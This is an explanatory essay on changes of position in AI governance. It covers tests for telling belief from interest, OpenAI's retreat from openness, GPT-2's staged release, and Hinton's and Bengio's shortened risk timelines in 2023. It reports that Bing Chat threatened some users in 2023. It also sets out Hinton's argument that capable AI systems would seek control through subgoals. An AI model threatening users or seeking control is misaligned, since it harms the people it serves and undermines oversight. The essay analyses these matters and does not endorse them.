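# Changes of position on AI governance, 2015–2026, and what drove them

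## How to identify a change of position and its cause

AI governance covers the laws, company policies and international agreements that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Between 2015 and 2026, many researchers, companies, political parties and governments changed their public positions on it. Some moved from opposing new rules to asking for them, some went the other way, and a few did both. The two obvious explanations for any such change are that the speaker learned something or that the speaker stood to gain. These are hard to tell apart because the speaker could give the same speech in either case.

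### The three disputes

The broadest dispute is over regulation. Under licensing, a developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases a model. A transparency law is milder. It requires developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents, but gives the government no power to block a model. Both kinds of rule usually apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, there is also disagreement over whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI. Preemption means that a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject, so a company can campaign for federal rules and against state ones at the same time without contradicting itself.

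Another dispute concerns open weights. A model's weights are the numerical parameters it acquires in training, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone run and modify the model. Publication helps outside researchers and small firms, but also people who want to remove the safeguards. The developer cannot take the weights back once they are published.

The dispute over national projects is about who should build the most powerful AI systems. A national project is an AI programme that a state funds, directs or owns. People often compare the idea with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

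Views on AI governance cannot be ranked on a single scale from "cautious" to "relaxed". Someone who mainly fears concentrated power may, for that one reason, oppose licensing and a national project and favour open weights, while someone who mainly fears misuse by terrorists may take the opposite side on all three. A person can therefore switch sides on one dispute to stay consistent on another.

### What counts as a change

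A position is what a person or body publicly says should be done. It is separate from belief, which outsiders cannot observe, and from conduct, such as the bills a company lobbies against, the models it releases, or the way a legislator votes. A researcher who worried about AI in private for years and then signs an open letter has changed position without changing belief. A company that praises regulation in general while lobbying against each particular bill has a position that does not match its conduct. A government's position can also change without any individual changing their mind, because new ministers can reverse a policy after an election.

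Some apparent reversals come from conditional positions, which have the form "do this if that happens". When the condition is met, the recommendation changes but the underlying view does not. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several such positions from the debate over regulation. In one, Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that governments should leave the existing regime only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI", meaning the risks it adds to those of ordinary computer systems. In a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy, seventeen co-authors likewise wanted a high standard of evidence before any highly committal policy. If one of them backs a strict law after a serious incident, that person has applied the same view to new facts.

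Casper and colleagues are suspicious of such conditions. The seventeen-author article ends with four milestones, including a taxonomy of risks. They think the milestones are too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have reached them, and that existing reports arguably meet them already. Casper and colleagues are participants in the dispute, who want governments to pass rules that generate evidence now, but their complaint is fair. A condition that no event could satisfy amounts to a refusal, so it matters whether the speaker said in advance what observation would be enough.

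People also bring priors to the evidence, meaning views they held before seeing it, including their general trust or distrust of governments and companies. Two people may learn the same fact from a demonstration of a model breaking into a computer network, yet support different policies. One trusts the state more than the developers and asks for licensing, while the other trusts neither and wants the weights published so that defenders everywhere can study the model.

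### Four possible causes

A new argument is a line of reasoning that the speaker had not encountered or had not taken seriously. If new arguments caused the changes, one would expect people to change their positions at scattered times, more often after a book or a long conversation than after a product launch, and to be able to say which step in their earlier reasoning they now reject. Their views on related questions should change too. For example, someone who comes to think that competition makes companies cut corners on safety should also start to worry about competition between states.

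Capability evidence is what test results, incidents and everyday use reveal about what AI systems can do. If it is driving changes of position, they should bunch together after a particular result and appear among people with different employers and different politics. People whom the result surprised should change more, since anyone who forecast it correctly has little reason to move. However, developers see much of this evidence first and need not share it. Casper and colleagues recall that Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant threatened some users in early 2023, and that Microsoft never published a report on what happened. An insider can therefore seem to change position for no reason, months before anyone else learns what the insider saw.

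Party realignment occurs when a party or its leader adopts a new position and supporters follow. The signs are a change soon after an election or a leader's statement, a split along party lines among people with similar expertise, and the adoption of the new view together with views on unrelated subjects.

If commercial interest is the cause, a company's position should change with its place in the market. A leading firm may gain from licensing that smaller rivals cannot afford. A firm that lags may gain from open weights, which undercut the leader's prices, but may support them less once it catches up. When rules serve the firms they ought to restrain, the result is called regulatory capture. Capture is easier to suspect than to prove. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a match between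 a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture.

Moyson (2018), in *Policy learning over a decade or more and the role of interests*, surveyed 376 experienced people from 38 organisations that took part in opening Belgium's railways and electricity sector to competition. Respondents reported how their policy preferences had changed and how the reform had affected them and their organisations. Their preferences had shifted towards their own interests, and more strongly towards their employer's. In a regression that included both, only the employer's interests had a statistically significant effect. The shift was no weaker among people who said that such interests mattered little to them in everyday life.

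The effect of interests was modest. Moyson credits them with about 11% of the variation in how preferences evolved, but control variables such as sector and gender explain 6% on their own, so interests add nearer five or six percentage points. A single survey can also make people's answers look more consistent than their histories were. The respondents were individuals, and a company that answers to shareholders may well follow its interests far more closely than its employees follow theirs.

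### Six tests

Timing is the natural first check, because it can rule out any proposed cause that came after the change. Timing alone seldom establishes which of the remaining causes was responsible, because the release of an impressive model provides evidence of new capabilities, gives its developer a new product to protect and draws political attention, all in the same week.

A statement is better evidence of what the speaker believes if making it loses them money, a job or allies, because someone who did not believe it would have had little reason to make it. The losses have to outweigh any gains. A scientist who resigns from a company in protest, for example, gives up a salary but may gain an audience.

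The reason a speaker gave at the time is better evidence than one given in a memoir five years later, when the speaker knows how things turned out. It is stronger evidence if it answers the speaker's own earlier argument, and very weak evidence if it is a stock phrase. Casper and colleagues quote three pleas for more evidence before action, taken from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to the US Congress on tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress about a Californian AI bill. The three are hard to tell apart, so the wording of the 2024 letter cannot show whether it was sincere. Even a sincere account may not identify the cause, since Moyson's respondents drifted towards their interests whether or not they saw themselves as people who cared about them.

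A stronger test is whether the change lasts once incentives no longer favor it. While a speaker's beliefs and interests favor the same position, outsiders cannot tell which one explains it. A change in the government or the market may bring the two into conflict, and the speaker then has to choose. This may take years, and some speakers never face such a choice.

Lobbying records, release decisions and budgets often show whether an organization's conduct matches its new stated position. A company may honestly want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to follow it alone, because it would lose business to its rivals. How the company acts when a bill that would bind all of them is up for a vote is better evidence of its position.

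The last test compares people who changed their position with people who saw the same evidence or arguments and kept their old view. If the two groups differ mainly in who employs them, self-interest becomes a likelier explanation for one group's position. If they differ mainly in party, politics becomes the likelier explanation. If they had the same employer and the same politics and differed only in how much they already trusted governments, the effect of the evidence probably depended on that trust. This comparison takes the most work, and writers who describe only one person's change usually leave it out.

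### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an invented company, Tarn Labs, calls for the licensing of frontier models. One hypothesis, "belief", is that its leaders think the technology is dangerous enough to need a licence. The other, "interest", is that they ask for whatever rules suit the company. The numbers below are illustrative, and the two hypotheses start at even odds, 1 to 1.

Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the observation under one hypothesis, divided by its probability under the other. Suppose a company moved by belief would publicly call for licensing with probability 0.6. A company moved by interest would do so with probability 0.5, since the call brings good publicity and a licence would burden smaller competitors. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. If the two motives were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 1.2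 to 1 in favour of belief, a probability of about 55%, so the call is very weak evidence of the company's motive.

Two years later, a new government hostile to AI regulation takes office, and Tarn Labs still calls for licensing. A company that believed in licensing might do this with probability 0.5, since it could also give in to pressure or save its influence for later. For a company acting out of self-interest, the probability is 0.1. Tarn Labs' persistence is therefore 5 times as likely if it believed in licensing, which raises the odds that it did from 1.2:1 to 6:1 (1.2 × 5 = 6), or about 86%.

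Suppose instead that Tarn Labs had dropped the call. The probability of that is 0.5 if the lab held the position out of belief and 0.9 if it held it out of interest, so the odds of belief become 1.2 × 0.5 / 0.9, or 2 to 3, which is a probability of 40%. When a lab keeps a position that goes against its interests, that is good evidence of belief, while giving one up is only weak evidence against it. Sincere people give way under pressure too, so commentators are wrong to treat every retreat as proof of insincerity.

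The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.1. If a self-interested company had a reputation for consistency to protect, it might keep to its call with probability 0.3, and the odds would be 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real company, but a critic who writes them down at least has to say how a company without the belief would have behaved.

### Which beliefs give way first

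One of the main tools political scientists use to study changes of position is the advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier set out in *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change* (1988) and developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith. In this framework, officials, companies, researchers and journalists who share beliefs about a policy area form coalitions and try to turn those beliefs into law. Sabatier ranked beliefs in three layers. *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* (Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues, 2025) summarises them in a review of the literature. Deep core beliefs are fundamental values that apply across all policy areas. Policy core beliefs are a person's basic orientation and priorities within one area. Secondary aspects concern the instruments for reaching a goal.

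In AI governance, a general distrust of state power would be a deep core belief. The view that the state should be able to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model belongs to the policy core. The model size that triggers a reporting duty is a secondary aspect.

The central prediction of *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) is that people will give up secondary aspects of their beliefs before they admit weaknesses in the policy core. The framework also predicts that the line-up of allies and opponents in a major controversy will stay fairly stable for a decade or so. On this view, it is unremarkable if a supporter of regulation swaps one reporting threshold for another. A move from "the state should keep out" to "the state should be able to say no" is rarer and needs a stronger explanation.

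Weible and Nohrstedt list four routes to change in the core of a government programme: a shock from outside the policy area, a shock within it, learning, and a negotiated agreement. At least one is necessary, but none is sufficient. Markard (2015) found, for example, that the coalitions in Swiss energy policy stayed largely stable after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. But beliefs within them grew more varied, and by 2013 a majority of the participants supported a transition to other energy sources. Counting only those who switched coalitions would have missed most of this change.

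The framework also gives some reason to expect rival camps on AI to learn slowly from each other. According to Weible and Nohrstedt, opponents learn from each other most readily when the conflict is moderate and both sides accept the same data and theory. Rival camps can sometimes agree on the data and theory behind evidence about present models, but rarely on those behind forecasts of what future models might do.

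Studies of other policy areas support these predictions only in part. Some coalitions hold together and others lose members, and one study of Danish pharmacy policy found learning in the policy core, where the theory predicts little. The reasoning also becomes circular if an analyst decides which beliefs were "secondary" after seeing which ones changed, because the prediction then cannot fail. Dowding (2018), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, argues that the framework mostly describes particular cases, that most of its hypotheses are relatively trivial and that few have empirical confirmation. Scholars have kept using it nonetheless, and Jenkins-Smith and Weible (2025) gathered eleven new case studies from around the world in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*.

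Critics mainly object that the framework gives too little weight to self-interest. Sabatier allowed for material motives from the start, but Pechmann and Hinkel (2026), in *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy*, observe that empirical studies tend to focus on beliefs about the good of society and overlook money and political influence. That would be a serious omission for AI, where some of the most vocal participants are companies with billions at stake. The layers of belief still help in judging how surprising a change is, but they are a poor guide to its cause unless one examines interests separately.

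### Whose changes get noticed

Anyone who collects cases from news coverage will overestimate how often people change their position, because reporters are more likely to write about someone who changed than about someone who thinks in 2026 what they thought in 2016. This selection bias can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 researchers read the same alarming test result and ten change their position. Reporters write about eight of those ten and four of the other 190. A reader who counts the stories will find that two thirds of the researchers changed their position, when the true share is 5%.

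A collection of first-person accounts will also overrepresent arguments, relative to interests, as causes of change. People who change their position because of an argument often write essays about it. Hardly anyone publishes an essay saying they changed position because it was better for business, and many who abandon a view just stop mentioning it.

Opponents' accounts err the other way. Researchers who use the coalition framework call the tendency to exaggerate adversaries' power and malice the "devil shift". An observer with this tendency will attribute unwelcome changes of position to money.

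The best way to avoid selecting only the conspicuous cases is to list the people or companies before looking at what they did, and then check every one. The list might be all the signatories of one letter or all the companies that a bill would have covered. Experiments on persuasion avoid the problem by counting every participant, but the participants are seldom ministers or chief executives.

### Several causes at once

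A company can have both beliefs and interests, so the Tarn Labs example simplified matters by setting one against the other. Pechmann and Hinkel studied one such mixture in German policy on munitions dumped at sea after the Second World War, of which roughly 1.6 million tonnes remain in the country's waters. For years, the pursuit of money and influence helped keep the policy unchanged, and the authorities removed munitions only when there was immediate danger. Later, those interests aligned with environmental goals, and people with quite different motives worked together to call for systematic clearance. It would therefore be inaccurate to name either motive as the real one.

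One cause can also act through another. For a minister, a model that finds security flaws is evidence of capability. For its developer, it is a legal liability and perhaps a reason to want licensing. For a party leader, it may be an opportunity once voters become alarmed. Interest can also act earlier, by affecting which arguments a person hears at work and which of those they are comfortable accepting.

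In such cases it helps to look for people who were exposed to only one of the two causes. A university scientist with no stake in the company may have seen the same test results as its chief executive, while a rival firm may face the same commercial pressures without having seen the results. If only the scientist changes position, the evidence probably mattered. If only the rival does, commercial interest becomes the better explanation. If both do, each cause may have been enough on its own.

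## OpenAI's turn away from openness, 2015–2023

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that promised to share its research. By March 2023 it charged for access to its best model and would not disclose the model's size. Both a safety argument and a commercial motive could explain the change. OpenAI explained most of the steps publicly, and a lawsuit later revealed its founders' private emails, so it is possible to tell when the argument and the motive each appeared.

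### The founding promise

At its launch, OpenAI (2015) described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Sam Altman, who co-chaired the organisation with Elon Musk, told the journalist Steven Levy that OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence but would "just be open source and useable by everyone". Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) reprinted the exchange a few days later. The two chairmen mainly feared that one company or person would control a superhuman system. They reasoned that many people with AI could restrain the occasional bad actor.

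The founders were more guarded in private. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a message of 20 November 2015 in which Altman planned to have the bylaws require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher, made a similar point in public that December. "We are not obligated to share everything", he told Fan (2015) in *Inside OpenAI*, adding that the name was in that sense a misnomer and that sharing was only the default. Openness was therefore conditional from the start, though Altman did not mention the condition in his interview.

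*OpenAI Announced* (2015), which Brockman and Sutskever signed as technology chief and research director, called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same wording. On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends "as possible". That edit may date from the first week after the announcement, since Slate Star Codex quoted the shorter version on 17 December 2015. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024, after including it in every earlier one.

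### The email of January 2016

The Slate Star Codex post attacks OpenAI's plan. It describes a careful developer, who wants years to test a powerful system, and a careless one, who wants to finish first. If the careful developer publishes everything, the careless one can download the work and run the system before the testing is done. This matters most in a "hard takeoff", where AI goes from modest to superhuman ability within weeks and nobody has time to react. The post argues that openness is beneficial only if progress is slow and the systems are easy to control.

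On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, sent Musk a link to the post and asked for counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever answered within the hour. According to the thread in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026), Sutskever restated the argument without disputing it and concluded that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed in a reply five minutes later.

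OpenAI had nothing to sell at that point, and its first known terms with Microsoft, for cheap computing, date only from September 2016. Revenue therefore cannot explain why Sutskever expected OpenAI to become less open, but the argument he had just read can.

The email does show a self-interested motive, but it favours openness. OpenAI was competing for a few dozen researchers who liked to publish. Musk had written in December that the whole point of the launch announcement was "to attract top talent", and the day after the launch OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each to fend off counteroffers. Hassabis had an interest too, since OpenAI's founders had set it up largely as a counterweight to Google.

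### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher known for the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gave the question its fullest treatment at the time in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). The paper took openness to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and ideas as soon as practicable. The finished version cites a blog post of 22 February, so it came too late to have prompted the January email, but it was circulating by 4 May, when O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) recommended it.

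Bostrom's case against openness on grounds of speed is mild. Sharing existing techniques spreads them immediately, but a general rule of openness might reduce investment, since firms could no longer profit from keeping ideas to themselves. Bostrom's best guess was that a laboratory that chooses to share its basic research speeds up progress somewhat. Faster progress brings benefits sooner but leaves less time to solve the "control problem" of making AI systems do what their designers intend.

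Bostrom gave more weight to races between developers. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the front. A safety mechanism might take six months to build after the rest of the system works, or make the system a hundred times slower. Only a developer with a long lead can accept such a delay or slowdown, and the more close rivals there are, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without the mechanism.

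A small model in the paper illustrates how openness can also help small groups. An AI needs *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given one at a rate *r* per year. Within *y* years, a lone researcher finds them all with probability (1 − e^(−ry))^k, and a group of *n* with probability (1 − e^(−rny))^k. Take the invented figures *ry* = 0.1 and *n* = 10. If three ideas are missing, the group is about 290 times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all. If other people have published two of the three, the group is less than 7 times as likely to find the remaining one.

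Wider access also spreads dangerous abilities. At some stage of technology, attack may be much cheaper than defence. Bostrom's example is an engineered microorganism that is cheap to make but prohibitively expensive to guard against. The more independent actors can make it, the more likely it is that one of them will release it. Developers who share code will build similar systems, which could all have the same flaw. This weakens the reply Musk would have made, that many AIs can hold each other in check.

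Bostrom still favoured some openness, because outsiders can correct a developer's wishful thinking about safety and because openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. He recommended openness about safety techniques and goals. For code and science, he considered the policy in Sutskever's email, to start open and close later, but saw a problem with it. Openness was attractive mainly because it could prevent a monopoly, and a laboratory that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not credibly committed to sharing the final product.

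*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) disputed the Slate Star Codex post and called for overwhelming public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects. That August, *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) reported that AI safety researchers disagreed among themselves and that many of them feared concentrated power.

### The Charter and the staged release of GPT-2

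OpenAI made Sutskever's expectation public in its Charter of April 2018. It wrote that it still published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did, it would stop competing with that project and assist it. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

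By then OpenAI was also concerned with money. In the Charter, it anticipates needing "substantial resources". Replying to a lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI (2024) said it had realised in early 2017 that AGI would take vast computing power, costing billions of dollars a year. By late 2017 the founders had decided to create a for-profit company. The Charter is therefore weaker evidence of a pure safety motive than the 2016 email.

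OpenAI first acted on the clause on 14 February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2. The model was a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters that had learned to predict the next word on eight million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI was releasing only a much smaller version because of the risk of misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. The company called the decision an experiment, was not sure it was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

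The February announcement promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in a May update, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the company's stance. By November, however, OpenAI was calling staged release the original plan.

| 2019 | Version published | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI withholds the dataset, the training code and the larger versions |
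| March | None | OpenAI discusses publication norms at a dinner with the Partnership on AI, a forum of companies and non-profits |
| May | 355 million | Selected partners get the two larger versions; other researchers reveal GROVER, a similar model, and keep its large versions back |
| June | None | OpenAI testifies in Congress on synthetic media |
| August | 774 million | NVIDIA trains a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters; researchers at Brown University publish a replication of the full model |
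| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI publishes the full model |

In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Its partners at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had first picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would.

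The November findings were mixed. Readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Outside such tests, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no instances of such use, and it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

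That result is hard to interpret because no comparable model was released all at once. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been dangerous. The last stage tested very little, because larger models were already public by November.

### How critics replied

Many academics thought the danger was imaginary. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarized their view that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to generate media hype. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher, called the decision the "opposite of open" and said it thwarted reproducibility. Mark Riedl, another researcher, thought that withholding the model inflated its importance and let OpenAI "talk about saving the world". The charge of hype has some force,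 since OpenAI got the attention whether or not the danger was real.

Others objected that delaying release could not work. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that the strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate, then replicated it and published the weights. On the other side, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that researchers had to consider the misuse of what they released.

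At least one replicator, the student Connor Leahy, was open to persuasion. Leahy trained a model of the same size, though it performed significantly worse, and planned to publish it. In *Addendum*, Leahy asked readers for arguments against the plan, and in the end did not publish the model. Leahy had no product to protect, and neither did the University of Washington and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, whose researchers held back the larger versions of GROVER. Some people with no revenue at stake evidently accepted the case for caution, though the Brown team, who also had none, did not.

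### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company inside the non-profit, which limited investors' returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI still published the full GPT-2 afterwards, which it probably would not have done if it had been determined to sell access to the model. But larger models were already in circulation, so GPT-2 was not worth much as a product.

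OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020, opened a paid interface to selected users in June and granted Microsoft an exclusive licence in September, according to the chronology in Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI*. It never published the weights. When it announced the interface, OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing them: sales would pay for its research, few outsiders could run so large a model, and it could cut off customers who misused it. OpenAI became more restrictive even though the staged release of GPT-2 had turned up no strong evidence of misuse. It said it feared that more reliable text would attract more misuse. That fear could explain the change, but so could the wish for revenue.

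When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI also stopped describing how it built its models. The technical report omits the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason for the time being and that safety would matter more later. He said of OpenAI's early openness, "Flat out, we were wrong," and argued that publishing AGI made no sense if it was going to be extremely powerful.

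Sutskever had reached the same conclusion by January 2016, when he defended openness as a way to recruit. The later shift is therefore better described as a condition being met than as a change of mind. But the condition, "as we get closer to building AI", names no threshold, so OpenAI could decide for itself when it had been met.

Sutskever's remark about competition is the best evidence of why OpenAI was secretive about GPT-4, because a company that wants to look responsible gains little by ranking safety second. The remark does not prove that the safety argument was a pretext. On Bostrom's account, a careful developer protects its lead so that it can slow down later, but a company that only wants profit would protect its lead too. Giving up some of that lead for safety would distinguish OpenAI from such a company, and secrecy about GPT-4 did not require it to do so.

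Self-interest also explains why OpenAI was so open at first, which the safety argument does not. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that large computing clusters mattered less. While researchers were the scarce resource, publishing helped attract them. Once the founders decided in 2017 that computing power was the bottleneck, they needed investors, and investors wanted OpenAI to have something to sell. The market had changed again by the time OpenAI returned to open weights in 2025.

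### What Musk's lawsuit added

In February 2023 Musk complained that OpenAI, created as an open-source counterweight to Google, had become "closed source" and "effectively controlled by Microsoft". He sued a year later, calling OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft in his complaint (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI responded by publishing Sutskever's email and Musk's reply to it, "Yup". In the body of OpenAI's response, the quotation from Sutskever's email stopped just before the clause about recruitment.

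The emails undercut Musk's claim that OpenAI betrayed a shared understanding by becoming less open. In March 2016 Musk also approved Greg Brockman's draft reply to a fact-checker at *Wired*, which said it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. But agreeing that OpenAI need not share its science did not mean agreeing to an exclusive licence for Microsoft. Both sides chose their quotations to win a case, and Musk had founded a rival company, xAI, in March 2023.

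The emails show that in 2017 the founders still feared concentrated power, which had been their justification for openness in 2015, although Sutskever had already stopped regarding openness as the lasting remedy. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a message from that year's talks on a for-profit company, in which Brockman and Sutskever objected to terms under which Musk "could become a dictator if you chose to". Because the emails date from 2016 and 2017, they don't show how much that fear still mattered in 2020, when OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to a single company.

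## Leading researchers change their minds about AI risk in 2023

Within three months of GPT-4's release in March 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research had helped make such models possible, said publicly that they had misjudged how soon AI could become dangerous. Hinton, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, had spent half a century on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain, and had worked at Google since 2013. Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta and was not alarmed by these models.

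### Hinton's old view and his new one

Hinton had long loathed autonomous weapons and worried that leaders like Vladimir Putin would use AI to produce fake news. But he told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat", the possibility that AI would wipe out humanity. By May 2023 he thought there was "a significant chance" of it.

Hinton's estimate of the time until AI would be smarter than people had shrunk to "maybe 20 years, maybe five years". He had previously "thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away," he told the *New York Times*, as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023). Other accounts give a higher old figure. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, wrote that Hinton once thought his project might come to fruition in a century, and the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) also mentions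 a century. These are all recollections from after he changed his mind, so nobody can say exactly what he would have forecast in 2015, but they agree that he did not expect to live to see it.

Hinton was reluctant to put a number on the danger. When Lazarus pressed him, he said that someone who faces two alternatives and understands very little should say 50%, reasoning he called a very sloppy version of Pascal. He was admitting ignorance, so it would be a mistake to quote the 50% as a forecast.

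### What the models could do

Asked what had changed, Hinton pointed to Google's PaLM, which could explain why a joke was funny. He said this "shocked" him. Google had published examples of such explanations in April 2022, about a year before he spoke out, so PaLM alone cannot explain the timing. ChatGPT, released that November, added to his unease. Rothman reports that Hinton sent Fox News a one-line reply, "Fox News is an oxy moron", and then asked ChatGPT to explain it. ChatGPT first answered that the line meant Fox News was fake news. When Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", it suggested the line meant that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin.

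Hinton took such answers as evidence of understanding. Critics called language models glorified autocomplete because developers train them to predict the next word. Hinton replied that predicting the next word of an explanation or a joke really well requires understanding the text, so training for prediction forces a system to understand. A statistician's blog post, *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023), disputes this from experience. The statistician spends much of a research meeting doing something similar to autocomplete, listening to a problem and responding with whatever related issue comes to mind. If people can give useful answers on autopilot, a good answer is weaker evidence of understanding than Hinton supposed. The disagreement may matter little for the question of danger, though, because a system that gives good enough answers can be used to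 do harm whether or not it understands them.

### Why digital systems might learn better than brains

Hinton set out the other half of his case, which concerned hardware, in a lecture at Cambridge on 25 May 2023. The abstract is in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). A brain is an analogue device that runs on about 30 watts, but what it learns depends on the quirks of its cells. No one can copy the connection strengths from one brain into another, because the two are wired differently. A pupil has to imitate what the teacher says and does, which is slow, and a brain's knowledge is lost when it dies. Hinton called this "mortal" computation.

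A digital model uses far more energy, but it is a list of numbers that runs identically on any suitable machine. Suppose *N* copies start with the same weights *w*. Each trains on different material and computes a change to its weights, giving Δ₁ to Δ_N. Every copy then updates its weights to *w* + (Δ₁ + … + Δ_N)/*N*, so it also learns from the material the others trained on. This works because a given weight has the same function in every copy.

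Bengio, who took up the argument, put the information rate of human speech at 39 bits per second. If a model has a trillion weights and shares a 16-bit change for each one, a single round of sharing moves 16 trillion bits, which would take a person about 13,000 years to say aloud. This comparison overstates the gap because most of those bits carry very little knowledge, but the gap would still be enormous after a large correction.

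Engineers had been training networks on many machines in parallel for years, so none of this was new. Hinton saw new meaning in it once he recognized how much knowledge the models held. In a talk that Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he said that the models have far fewer connections than a brain but know a thousand times as much as a person. He had believed for 49 of his 50 years in the field that brains were better, but he now inferred that the models' way of learning might be better. That inference is open to doubt, because a language model is trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, so its knowledge partly reflects the amount of training text. A child also learns to speak from far fewer words.

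Hinton used the idea of subgoals to explain why an AI system's greater intelligence could make it a threat. Developers will let AI systems set their own subgoals because that makes the systems more useful, he argued, and more control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system will tend to seek control even if nobody designed it to want power. He could think of only one case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother, which works because evolution has made mothers find crying unbearable.

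### Bengio's shorter timelines

Bengio already cared about governance before he changed his mind, according to his August 2023 blog post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had worked on the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, and wanted rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He had also read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of AI systems whose goals differ from their own. Bengio understood the argument but carried on as before. He thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away" and would probably be too different from current systems for anyone to design safety measures yet.

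When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but over the next month or two its command of language increasingly impressed him. GPT-4 then showed clear progress at deliberate reasoning, which researchers call "system 2" ability. Bengio had argued in his papers that neural networks lacked some ingredient needed for such reasoning, yet GPT-4 seemed to have improved mainly through more computing power and data. He had also spent two years on a method of his own that might close the remaining gap. He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

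Bengio's figures are rough. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, gives 95% confidence for the same interval, but applies it to superhuman AI and puts his earlier range at 20 to 100 years. The direction of the change is still clear, and it is what one would expect if capability evidence were the cause, because the results contradicted a view he had defended in print. Russell's argument had been available to him for four years, but it affected what he did only once he thought the danger was near.

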